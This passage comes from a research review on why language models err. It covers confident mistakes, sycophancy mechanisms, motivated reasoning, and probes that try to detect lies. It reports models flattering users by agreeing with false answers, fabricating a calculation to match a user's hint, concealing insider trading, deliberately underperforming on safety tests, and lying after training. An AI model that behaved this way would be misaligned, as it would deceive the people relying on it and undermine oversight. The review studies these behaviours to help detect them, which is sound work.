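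Comparing answers to differently worded prompts could therefore expose many of these errors. Simhi and colleagues tested two kinds of realistic prompt and divided the number of confident errors that occurred under both by the number that occurred under either. For Llama on Natural Questions, this overlap was 26% with token probability as the measure of confidence. If both prompts produce equally many confident errors, about 41% of those under one recur under the other. Across the models and the two confidence measures reported, this recurrence rate ranges from 23% to 58%. The remaining errors either become correct answers or are no longer confident under the other prompt.

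The overlap was higher than for the same number of randomly chosen errors (5% for Llama), so the researchers conclude that certainty misalignment isn't just noise. That seems right, but the overlap doesn't show that these errors have a special cause. If a question has only a few plausible answers, the model might be highly certain under any prompt.

Methods that decline to answer when certainty is low did well on errors in general but, almost by definition, poorly on certainty misalignment. Probes lost much less of their accuracy. They did worse on associated hallucinations, perhaps because a model that can give the right answer still has some trace of it in its hidden states. But the two experiments used different questions and models, so they can't settle this.

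The earlier paper *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that certainty misalignment persists in larger models and in those trained as assistants. It also found that instruction tuning (training a model to follow requests) made certainty a worse guide to errors. In *HACK*, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors on known questions had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. For the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9.

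### Does the problem grow with scale?

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, looked for the right answer in the model's output probabilities at the moment it gives a wrong one. Their 18 models, from the Qwen and Llama families, have 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers added up the probability of every first token that could begin an accepted form of the right answer:

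*P*(right answer) = sum of *p*(*v*) over all such tokens *v*

They called a wrong answer a commitment failure if this total was at least 0.2. In one example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. Its various names begin with "Saint" (0.24), "St" (0.12) and "C" (0.13), which add up to about half of the probability. But the most likely single token was "Mos" (0.31), so the model began a different answer.

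In instruction-tuned models, commitment failures rose from 16% of wrong answers in the smallest models to 47% in Llama-3.1-70B. In about 80% of these failures, however, the wrong answer merely shared its first token with the right one. If the right answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", the probability of "Adam" may have reflected Levine from the beginning. Stronger evidence comes from failures where the first tokens differ, which made up 2.9–10.2% of wrong answers.

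The next table shows instruction-tuned models, each of which answered 3,000 questions. We calculated the last column from the published counts. It is the number of errors with a different first token divided by the number of questions on which the right answer had a total of at least 0.2, whether or not the model gave that answer.

| Model | Wrong answers | Commitment failures, share of wrong answers | Different first token, share of wrong answers | Different first token, share of questions with the right answer at 0.2 or more |
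|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,559 | 16% | 3.3% | 10.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,018 | 33% | 8.8% | 11.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,659 | 47% | 10.2% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2,751 | 16% | 2.9% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2,117 | 32% | 6.0% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,908 | 41% | 6.0% | 6.3% |

Yeom and colleagues conclude that larger models more often go wrong on what they know, but the last column doesn't support that. Larger models have the right answer available on many more questions, so they have more chances to miss it, and they make fewer errors of other kinds. Llama's errors with a different first token rose from 84 at 1 billion parameters to 170 at 70 billion, but they fell slightly as a share of the questions where the model could have made such an error. Qwen's share roughly halved.

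Confidence in the wrong answer did grow. In the cases with a different first token, the average probability of that token rose with model size from 0.33 to 0.49 in instruction-tuned Llama models and from 0.31 to 0.57 in Qwen. It stayed near 0.30 in base models of the same sizes. Instruction tuning therefore seems to increase the models' confidence in these errors. It doesn't explain why commitment failures become a larger share of errors, since that share also rose in Llama's base models, from 18% to 40%.

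The paper's explanation of the errors also needs a qualification. It mainly argues that the model gives the right answer as much total probability as in comparable correct cases, but spreads it over several spellings. For Qwen3.5-9B, though, that total was about 0.26 in the failures and 0.79 in the correct cases, so the groups weren't well matched. In large instruction-tuned models, the wrong answer usually had more probability than all forms of the right one combined. Adding up the spellings before choosing a token corrected only about 2% of these errors in the two largest instruction-tuned models, and about 6% in their base versions.

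Commitment failures with a different first token are less coherent than certainty misalignment, at least as measured by agreement between runs. In Qwen2.5-72B, the wrong token had an average probability of 0.57 and was typically about 1.65 times as probable as the right answer, so the right answer had a probability of roughly 0.35. If the program sampled tokens instead of always taking the most probable one, about a third of runs would start on the right answer. The definition of this type of failure excludes the most confident errors, those where the model gives the wrong token a probability above 0.8.

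All of this applies to short answers. For full-sentence answers, the paper gives conflicting results. It reports in one place that the right answer has an average probability of 0.77 just before an error, and in another that it has almost none.

### Early commitment in longer reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, it can settle on a wrong path long before the final answer. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) tested how well token-level signals predict failure as more of the reasoning is included. In 14 combinations of model and task, from five model families, prediction improved up to some point and then got worse as later tokens diluted the early signal. In several of these, the decline was small enough to be due to chance. Where the decline was real, most of the evidence of the error was near the start, and averaging the signals over the whole text would partly hide it.

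More reasoning doesn't always undo an early mistake. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) asked an open model several versions of one question about whether to walk or drive. Over 210 runs, the model wrongly recommended walking 194 times, correctly recommended driving ten times, and gave no clear answer six times. Nine of the ten correct answers came when the model could first reason for up to 4,096 tokens. Even with this reasoning, at least 17 of every 20 runs were wrong, including when the prompt specified that the car was parked in the user's driveway.

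## Sycophantic answers

A model can also answer wrongly because of what the user says. Sycophancy is giving the answer the user appears to favour instead of the correct one. For example, a model that would otherwise have answered "Canberra" might answer "Sydney" if the user writes "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney" before asking the question.

Sycophantic answers are common in small open models. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with about 7 billion parameters on multiple-choice exam questions to which a user's wrong opinion had been added. The models chose the user's answer 64% of the time on average, with a range from 47% to 95%. They would have got some of these questions wrong anyway, so the figures overstate how often the opinion displaced a right answer.

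### Conflict or redirection

Researchers have proposed two accounts of what happens inside a model when it agrees with a user who wrongly says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. In the conflict account, the middle layers still arrive at "Canberra", and later layers override it. In the redirection account, the user's opinion enters the computation before the model has retrieved an answer, so the model retrieves "Sydney" in much the same way as it would normally retrieve "Canberra".

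The accounts make different predictions for some measures of coherence.

| Measure | Conflict | Redirection |
|---|---|---|
| Layer agreement | Low, because middle layers decode to "Canberra" | About as high as for a right answer |
| Run agreement, with the opinion in every prompt | Lower if the override sometimes fails | High |
| Structure of the computation | The model retrieves the right answer, then suppresses it | One orderly path leads from the user's words to "Sydney" |
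| Self-judgement in a new prompt without the opinion | The model rejects "Sydney" | The model rejects "Sydney" |

Removing the opinion and asking again should expose the error in either case. Layer agreement would only help if the conflict account is right.

### When the opinion takes effect

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the four answer options through Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. At each layer, they rescaled the logit of option *x* to

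score(*x*) = (logit of *x* − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit)

For example, logits of 12, 10, 8 and 4 become scores of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0. In Llama's first ten layers, neither the right answer nor the user's answer had a clear lead. Between layers 16 and 19, the right answer pulled ahead if the prompt was neutral, and the user's answer pulled ahead if the prompt contained an opinion. Despite the paper's title, the right answer never gained a strong lead when an opinion was present, which fits redirection better than conflict.

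To test for cause, they swapped hidden states between the two kinds of prompt. Inserting the neutral state into the opinion prompt reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and the opposite swap raised it to 47%. But they made these swaps at layer 32, Llama's last, where the hidden state almost entirely determines the next token. Replacing it there would change the answer no matter which layer the opinion had first affected.

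Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, repeated the swap at every layer. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and only questions that a model got right on its own and wrong after hearing an opinion. If Δ is the logit of the right answer minus that of the user's answer, the effect of inserting a neutral state is

restoration = (Δ after the swap − Δ with the opinion) / (Δ without the opinion − Δ with the opinion)

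Suppose Δ is 4 without the opinion and −2 with it. A swap that raises Δ from −2 to 1 reverses half of the drop (3/6).

In Llama, restoration began to rise around layer 12, although the logit lens showed no preference for any option until layer 17. As a control, the researchers left the opinion out and swapped the letters of two options, for example moving the right answer from D to B. Inserting the original state then had no effect before layer 17. The model therefore seems to register the opinion from about layer 12 and retrieve an answer from layer 17.

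A small set of attention heads in the earlier layers carried the user's opinion. Probes on the output of these heads could recover the user's answer but little about the right answer. The heads in later layers that retrieve the answer carried the right answer after a neutral prompt and the user's answer after a prompt with an opinion. Switching off a few of the early heads removed most of Llama's sycophancy and barely affected its accuracy on neutral prompts. In Mistral and Gemma, the user's opinion was spread over more heads.

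Eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same whether the user named the option or described hydrogen as "the lightest and most abundant element," so the early heads don't just copy a letter.

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mechanism in four model families, using passages that argued for a wrong answer. A few attention heads in the middle layers copy whichever option they attend to, and the passage shifts their attention to the wrong one. The heads' output jumped from one option to another without a gradual loss of certainty. A passage that offers reasons may not work like a bare opinion, but this result also favours redirection.

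If redirection is the usual mechanism, layer agreement can't identify these errors. In Chen and colleagues' results for Llama, the four options were about equally likely through layer 16, with or without an opinion in the prompt. Suppose those 16 layers match the final answer one time in four, by chance, and layers 17 to 31 all match it. Agreement is then (4 + 15)/31, or 0.61, for both right and sycophantic answers. These results are averages, so the right answer could still lead for a layer or two on some questions.

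### Signs that the model registers the error

The main case for conflict comes from *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026), which examines 12 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pandey ranked each model's attention heads by how much their output differed between true and false statements, and separately by how much it differed between users' correct and incorrect opinions. In each model, 40–87% of the top heads were on both lists. When Pandey silenced the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, the model agreed with false opinions 81% of the time, up from 28%, while its accuracy at judging facts hardly changed (69% to 70%).

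Pandey concludes that models detect the error and agree anyway. The experiment shows that these heads help Gemma resist a false opinion. It is weaker evidence about the cases in which Gemma agrees, because the model already resisted most of the time with the heads active. Gemma also judged facts equally well without the shared heads, which complicates the argument because they can't be its only means of recognising a false statement. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy was 50% before and after the heads were silenced, which is no better than guessing on true-or-false questions.

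Both accounts may be partly right. A model could represent internally that "Sydney" is false without ever retrieving "Canberra". A probe might then detect the falsehood even though no layer decodes to the right answer. A lens might miss it, especially in large models, since a mid-layer effect that Pandey measured with the logit lens shrank from 127% in Gemma-2-2B to zero in Llama-3.1-70B.

Conflict is more plausible when the user objects without proposing an answer. Chen and colleagues let the models answer correctly, then replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The conversation therefore already contained a correct answer to override. Only four of the ten most influential early heads were the same as when the user stated an opinion. Several of the other six encoded the original correct answer, and the researchers infer that these heads suppress it.

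Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, tested Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B with the same kind of challenge. The heads linked to sycophancy were mostly in the middle layers and attended strongly to the user's doubt. Llama abandoned 52% of its right answers without steering and 25% when these heads were steered, though random edits to attention heads also lowered the share to 43%. Steering the heads in Gemma lowered its share from 41% to 34%. A probe on Gemma's full hidden state distinguished sycophantic replies from firm ones with 99.6% accuracy, but steering along that probe's direction left the share at 41%.

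### Forms of sycophancy inside the model

Detectors for one form of sycophancy may not work on another. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (July 2026) compared two forms in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*. In factual sycophancy, a model corrects a false claim and then accepts it under pressure. In opinion sycophancy, it gives up a neutral position and endorses the user's view.

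The table gives AUROCs for probes that separate sycophantic from non-sycophantic replies.

| Model | Trained and tested on factual | Trained on factual, tested on opinion | Trained and tested on opinion | Trained on opinion, tested on factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The two forms of sycophancy have similar representations in Gemma and more distinct ones in Llama, and the cosine similarity between their steering directions was 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. In Llama, using a separate direction for each form reduced opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 14% for a single combined direction. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) similarly reports that one form of sycophancy depends on identifiable attention heads and two others on more distributed mechanisms.

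### Working backwards from the user's answer

A model can use written reasoning to justify a wrong suggestion instead of checking it. This is motivated reasoning, and the clearest example comes from the same Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that traced its responses to familiar names. The researchers asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and told it that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine is 0.8, that 5 × 0.8 = 4, and that 4 rounded down is 4.

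The attribution graph showed that Claude got 0.8 by dividing the 4 in the user's message by 5, the number it was about to multiply by. Claude also wrote 0.8 on an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, but there the graph contained features for calculating a square root, a difference that can't be seen in the written steps.

A model that already has a conclusion needs only one free choice to reach it, so each step can look sound. The multiplication and rounding are correct. The only false statement is the value of the cosine, which few readers could check in their heads. In a question without numbers, the model might choose which consideration to mention or how much weight to give it. A checker that examines each step's logic, or whether the steps fit together, would find little wrong.

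Many sycophantic explanations are internally inconsistent. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on factual and subjective questions. On factual questions, sycophantic reasoning most often supported another answer, or none, and then abruptly concluded in the user's favour. A careful reader could catch this inconsistency. On subjective questions, the models more often gave a one-sided case for the user's preference.

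Writing out the reasoning also helped more often than it hurt. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that Llama-3.1-8B had originally got right, the model switched to the wrong answer 51% of the time if it answered directly and 25% of the time if it reasoned first. The rate fell in four other models too, but rose from 8% to 17% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A model that follows a hint without mentioning it isn't necessarily hiding anything. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* points out that models write down intermediate results, such as a converted number, because they need them later. A hint is already in the prompt, so the model may not need to repeat it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) adds that any written account of a highly parallel computation must leave things out. Claude's cosine is different because the text presents a number as the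 result of a calculation that never took place.

### Where a reasoning model gives in

In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) looked for the sentences that commit a reasoning model to the user's answer. The four models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each conversation built up some social pressure before the user asked a school science question and suggested a wrong answer. Duszenko cut the model's reasoning off before and after each sentence, generated 20 continuations from each point, and calculated

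importance = share of right answers without the sentence − share of right answers with it

If 16 of 20 continuations starting before a sentence are correct, and 5 of 20 starting after it are correct, the sentence's importance is 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55. A sentence with an importance of at least 0.5 counts as a strong sycophantic anchor.

In one conversation, the user said that a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village, then suggested that "tidal waves and sedimentation" are typical of the boundaries between tectonic plates. The model favoured the right answer, earthquakes and volcanoes, until the fifth sentence of its reply mentioned the village. The log of the ratio of the right answer's probability to that of the user's answer then fell from 5.4 to −2.4. If the logarithm is natural, the odds went from about 220 to 1 in favour of the right answer to 11 to 1 against it.

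In the Llama-based model, 87% of sycophantic responses contained a strong anchor, but only 13% of correct responses contained a sentence that raised accuracy by as much. Duszenko infers that correct reasoning is spread over many steps. A simpler explanation is that these models are usually likely to be right from the start, which leaves little room for one sentence to add 50 points. Duszenko's count of 1,462 strong sycophantic anchors in 509 responses is also puzzling, because it averages nearly three per response, and accuracy can fall by 50 points only twice before it has to recover.

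Duszenko then compared probes with a classifier given only the words of each sentence. The table shows balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class, for anchors with an importance of at least 0.2.

| Model | Probe | Text classifier | Probe's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.9% | 76.7% | 15.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% | 2.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.0% | 74.4% | −0.4 |
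| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2% | 75.9% | −8.7 |

Hidden states therefore add a lot in Llama and nothing in Falcon. The Llama result suggests a signal that the vocabulary doesn't show, although a language model reading the same sentences might find more than a word-based classifier can. Falcon combines a transformer with Mamba, a different design that keeps part of its information outside the hidden states Duszenko probed. Duszenko suggests that Falcon's signal is in that part, but hasn't tested this. The Falcon figures also conflict, since the paper reports the probe at layer 34 as 79% accurate in one place and at chance in another.

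### Detecting a hint's influence before and after the reasoning

Duszenko concludes that agreement builds up as the model reasons. At the end of the prompt, probes were 55% accurate for the Llama-based model and 63–68% for the others, and they reached 73–78% at the anchor. But 68% is well above guessing, so for some models part of the signal was present before the reasoning began. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports that instruction-tuned models often settle on an answer before they write any reasoning.

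In March 2026, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, tested for such a signal directly. They gave Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's suggestion, an answer already written in the model's own turn, or a tag in the prompt's formatting. They sorted the responses by comparing each answer with the one the model gave without the hint:

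- Motivated: the model switches to the hinted option.
- Resistant: the model keeps its own answer, which differs from the hint.
- Aligned: the model chooses the hinted option with or without the hint.

Before the model wrote anything, probes could predict which cases would turn out to be motivated, with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.82. Duszenko's early signal was weaker, but the two results are compatible because the prompts, the measure and the kind of probe all differ. The probes may partly detect how unsure the model is. Feng and colleagues found that models give in more often on questions they had originally got wrong, so a measure of difficulty alone would predict motivated cases with some success.

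Once the model has finished reasoning, the hard task is to separate motivated answers from aligned ones, since both match the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin kept only reasoning that didn't mention the hint. Their probes applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that read the whole text. The margin was clear for Qwen and Gemma and smaller for Llama. Probes applied before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5 nano. A more capable model reading the text might reduce the later probes' lead.

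On exam questions that included a hint from an expert, a probe trained to identify the hinted option from layer 20 of Qwen was 99% accurate at the start of the reasoning, close to chance in the middle and 95% accurate near the end. The model seems to return to the hint as it approaches its answer. But the hinted option was also easy to identify when the model didn't follow the hint, so its presence in the hidden states isn't evidence that the hint determined the answer.

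### When the user is right

Claude's answer of 4 was wrong if the 23,423 is in radians, the usual convention in mathematics. The cosine is then about 0.755, and five times that rounds down to 3. In degrees, the cosine is about 0.92, five times that is 4.60, and the user's 4 is correct. Claude could have written the same three lines by the same process in either case. Someone who checked only the final answer would accept it in degrees, even though the 0.8 is still wrong.

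If a model adopts the user's answer, its accuracy on those questions is simply the user's accuracy. Let *m* be the model's accuracy on its own, *u* the user's, and *s* the share of questions on which the model defers, and assume that it defers equally often whoever is right. Then

accuracy = *s* × *u* + (1 − *s*) × *m*

A model that is right 70% of the time and defers to the user on half of all questions would score 80% with a user who is right 90% of the time, and 55% with one who is right 40% of the time. In most sycophancy experiments the user is always wrong, so the results don't show whether deferring helps or harms in ordinary use.

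Genadi and colleagues challenged Gemma's answers whether they were right or wrong. Out of every 100 answers, 21 changed from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right, so the challenges lowered Gemma's accuracy. Gemma changed about 40% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected about 23% of its wrong answers.

Deferring would do more good if models deferred mainly to people who are likely to be right. Wang and colleagues found almost no sign that they do. Agreement varied by at most 4.4 points between users who presented themselves as beginners and as experts. Feng and colleagues did find an effect when they attributed suggestions, all of them wrong, to "a Stanford professor". Qwen2.5-7B, answering directly, abandoned 84% of its right answers in that case, compared with 38% when the suggestion, also wrong, came from the user.

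A detector of motivated reasoning has the same limitation. Even a perfect one would show only that a hint changed the answer, not whether the new answer was better. Mirtaheri and Belkin used hints that named each option in turn, including the right one, so a model that moved from a wrong answer to the right one also counted as motivated. They caution that models may process correct hints differently from misleading ones.

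## Deceptive answers

A model often needs the right answer to produce a deceptive one, whereas a model that gives in to a user may never retrieve it. Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions and gets every one wrong. Guessing would get about 50 right, so the model must be working out the right answers in some form and reversing them. Its processing can be orderly throughout even though all its answers are false.

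Deception is an attempt to make someone believe something false, often by lying. A model lies if it asserts something it represents as false. Agreement across runs can't expose lies, because a model can tell the same lie on every run. Researchers have therefore tried to detect lies by training probes on hidden states.

### Lies, mistakes and role-play

A researcher has to know what a model believes to label its answer as a lie. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) follows Liars' Bench, a set of test cases for lie detectors. Much like the MASK benchmark, Liars' Bench infers a model's beliefs from what the model consistently asserts when it is under no pressure to lie. The table applies this method to a model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia.

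| Why the model answers "Sydney" | Its answer without pressure | What a lie detector could find |
|---|---|---|
| It is lying to the user | "Canberra" | A gap between belief and statement |
| It is honestly mistaken | "Sydney" | No gap |
| Its developers trained it to believe this | "Sydney" | No gap |
| It is playing a character who believes this | "Canberra" | A gap, but perhaps no intent to mislead |
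| It learned to answer this way after a trigger word | "Canberra" | Perhaps nothing, if the answer is a reflex |

Role-play is hard to classify. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a scenario from MASK in which the model is a secret service agent and the President asks about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely said that everything was secure, but it also described the agent's posture and steady gaze, as a novelist would. The model may have treated the prompt as a part to act, and an actor who speaks false lines isn't trying to deceive the audience. When told to stop role-playing after MASK prompts like this one, Gemini almost always described itself as Gemini again.

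A prompt can also change what a model takes to be true. Smith and colleagues used a system prompt to tell Gemini that it was Qwen, and Gemini kept to that identity under ordinary questioning. It gave up the identity more easily when the prompt told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed the model's belief, which would make "I am Qwen" a mistake rather than a lie.

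Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some open models can reliably mislead without saying anything false. A person selling a car that a previous owner crashed might do this by telling a buyer, "I've driven it for three years without a scratch." A probe for false statements has nothing to detect in such an answer.

### A probe for strategic deception

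The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, which Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published in 2025. They instructed Llama-3.3-70B to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then inserted the same factual sentence as its reply to both instructions. They trained the probe to identify the instruction from the model's hidden states. They left out the last five tokens of each sentence, so the probe couldn't rely on whether the completed sentence was true.

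The probe had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on held-out cases of strategic deception, including some where the model concealed insider trading and others where it deliberately did badly on a safety test. These scores are impressive for a probe trained only on simple facts.

Ranking deceptive answers above honest ones is easier than flagging them, which requires a threshold. The original paper reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers. The correction doesn't affect the AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold.

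It is also unclear what the probe detects. Its training examples all involve pretending, and the insider-trading test casts the model as a trading bot called Alpha. The probe may respond to a model playing a deceptive character, which Smith and colleagues distinguish from one trying to mislead its real user.

### Different kinds of lie

Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released later in 2025, contains 72,863 lies and honest answers written by four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The table shows how a probe on layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B, trained on similar pairs of instructions, did on six of the benchmark's seven datasets.

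| What the model lies about | Does the prompt encourage lying? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, to win a game | Yes | 1.00 |
| Facts, on instruction | Yes | 0.95 |
| Insider trading | Yes | 0.93 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | No, training does | 0.45 |
| The answer to a hazardous question | No | 0.41 |
| Whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | No | 0.12 |

The probe did well only where the prompt encouraged the model to lie, as we would expect if the probe had learned to recognise deceptive instructions. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, note that detectors tend to fail on lies that a reader couldn't infer from the transcript, where a probe would be most useful.

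The lowest score is partly due to the choice of layer. Al Zami and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on layer 40, and its AUROC for these denials of knowledge was 0.936. This probe usually scored the lies higher than the honest answers in the same dataset, but it still caught none of the 139 lies, because they all scored below the threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers.

Some of the labels may be wrong too. In an early version of the hazardous questions, the prompt asked for a single letter and said that a correct answer would help the user build a biological weapon. Smith and colleagues found that Gemma-3-27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately. That looks more like a refusal than an attempt to deceive. Liars' Bench has since revised the prompts.

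If lies differ this much, a probe might work better when its training matches the kind of lie. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes for Gemma-2-9B on many pairs of honest and deceptive instructions and tested them on ten datasets. Training on the original pair gave a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single pair, which they chose using separate examples, gave 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797.

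The last figure is optimistic, because choosing the best of 23 pairs after seeing the results would raise the average even if the differences were noise. But some gains are too large to dismiss as a result of this selection. On MASK questions about known facts, instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes, and the choice of layer for only 2.7%. On Llama-3.3-70B, wording accounted for 71.0%.

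The hidden states usually contain the information that a transferred probe misses. When Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested probes on the same dataset, the AUROC was at least 0.993 for nine of the ten datasets. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B on role-playing scenarios. It scored 0.706 on insider-trading reports and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. Restricting the probe to about 14 well-chosen directions in the hidden states raised these scores to 0.93 and 0.83.

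Choosing those directions required labelled examples of the new kind of lie. When Yoo and Skapars had a language model choose directions using descriptions of what activates them instead of labelled examples, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662.

### Models trained to lie

A detector that works on models instructed to lie may fail on a model that learned to lie in training. Testing this is difficult because training a model to claim that the sky is green could also make it believe the claim, or make it repeat the claim without any belief about it. In either case the model would not be lying, and a detector that found no lie would be right. Cooney and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie and found limited evidence that most of them held beliefs contrary to what they said.

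The researchers trained 13 models of their own from Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, each with 27 billion parameters. Some treated the user as female but denied knowing the user's gender. To check that such a model held this belief, they asked it to translate into languages where the grammar depends on gender. A model that believes the user is a woman should translate "I went" into French as "je suis allée" instead of the masculine "je suis allé". In tests like this, which were not part of the training, the Qwen 3.6 models acted on the intended belief 78% of the time and the Qwen 3.5 models 60%.

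The table compares lies that a prompt induced with lies that came from training. Guessing gives 0.5 on both measures.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted → trained | AUROC, prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |

The two probes seem to fail for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to produce the same secrecy about gender, Apollo's probe still did badly, so it has trouble with this type of lie whether it comes from prompting or training. The follow-up probe did well in that test (0.85), which suggests that training made the lies harder for it to detect.

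GPT-5.5 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 when given the models' written reasoning. But the researchers had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the model's belief, which gave this method an advantage.

The detectors identified prompted lies more accurately in more capable models. Across 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, the rank correlation between capability and balanced accuracy was 0.41 to 0.71, depending on the detector. Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors could contribute to a wider audit but can't yet support a confident claim about what a model believes.

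### Knowledge and persona directions

Al Zami and colleagues separated two signals that a lie detector might use, whether the model is acting deceptively and whether it knows the answer. For the first, they had models play deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a whistleblower. If **v** is a role's average hidden state, the persona direction is

**d** = average **v** over 12 deceptive roles − average **v** over 13 honest roles

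Scoring replies along this direction requires no labelled lies. At the middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B, these scores had a mean AUROC of 0.899 on five datasets from Liars' Bench, compared with 0.778 for a probe trained on instruction pairs at the same layer.

The knowledge direction was computed from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. The same denials of knowledge were inserted after every question. The direction is the average hidden state for the answerable questions minus the average for the unanswerable ones. Because the replies were identical, their wording couldn't have caused the difference.

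The clearest comparison uses replies in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. Llama gave exactly the same reply, "I do not know the answer," in 78 lies and 112 honest answers. The next table gives AUROCs for replies with matched wording. The lies and honest answers respond to different questions, so even a random direction can partly separate them. The last column therefore shows the score that only 2.5% of random directions exceed.

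| Model | Best persona direction | Knowledge direction | Random directions, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction passed this test on Llama and Mistral, and narrowly on Qwen. It failed on Gemma, although that test had only 34 lies. Persona directions mostly follow the wording of a denial. Al Zami and colleagues built one from roles that hide or lack knowledge. It flagged 88% of Llama's false denials, but also 95% of its honest ones.

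These results are consistent with a signal for what the model knows, but don't establish that one exists. The direction may partly detect the difference between an unanswerable question and an answerable one whose answer the model doesn't know. The direction also transferred poorly to models trained to hide the user's gender, with an AUROC of 0.861 on Llama, just above the limit for random directions (0.824), and 0.440 on Mistral.

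Neither direction would detect lies reliably. With thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, the persona direction caught 47% of Llama's lies and the knowledge direction caught 21%.

### When the truth and the expected answer coincide

The way researchers train a probe can make it seem that a deceptive model has lost track of the truth when it hasn't. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit correctly to an ally and the opposite to a rival.

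| Listener | Truth | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

If a probe trains only on conversations with allies, "true" and "what the model should say" are the same label on every example. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. The probe could learn to follow either, and nothing in its training data or in further tests on allies would show which. On rivals the labels are opposites, so

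AUROC for the truth + AUROC for the expected answer = 1

A probe that scores 0.006 for the truth therefore scores 0.994 for the expected answer. Adding conversations with rivals, labeled with the true bit, to the training data rules out a probe that merely follows the expected answer. The table compares the two kinds of probe at the final layer on new conversations with rivals.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies only | Probe trained on both |
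|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to deceive rivals | 80% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
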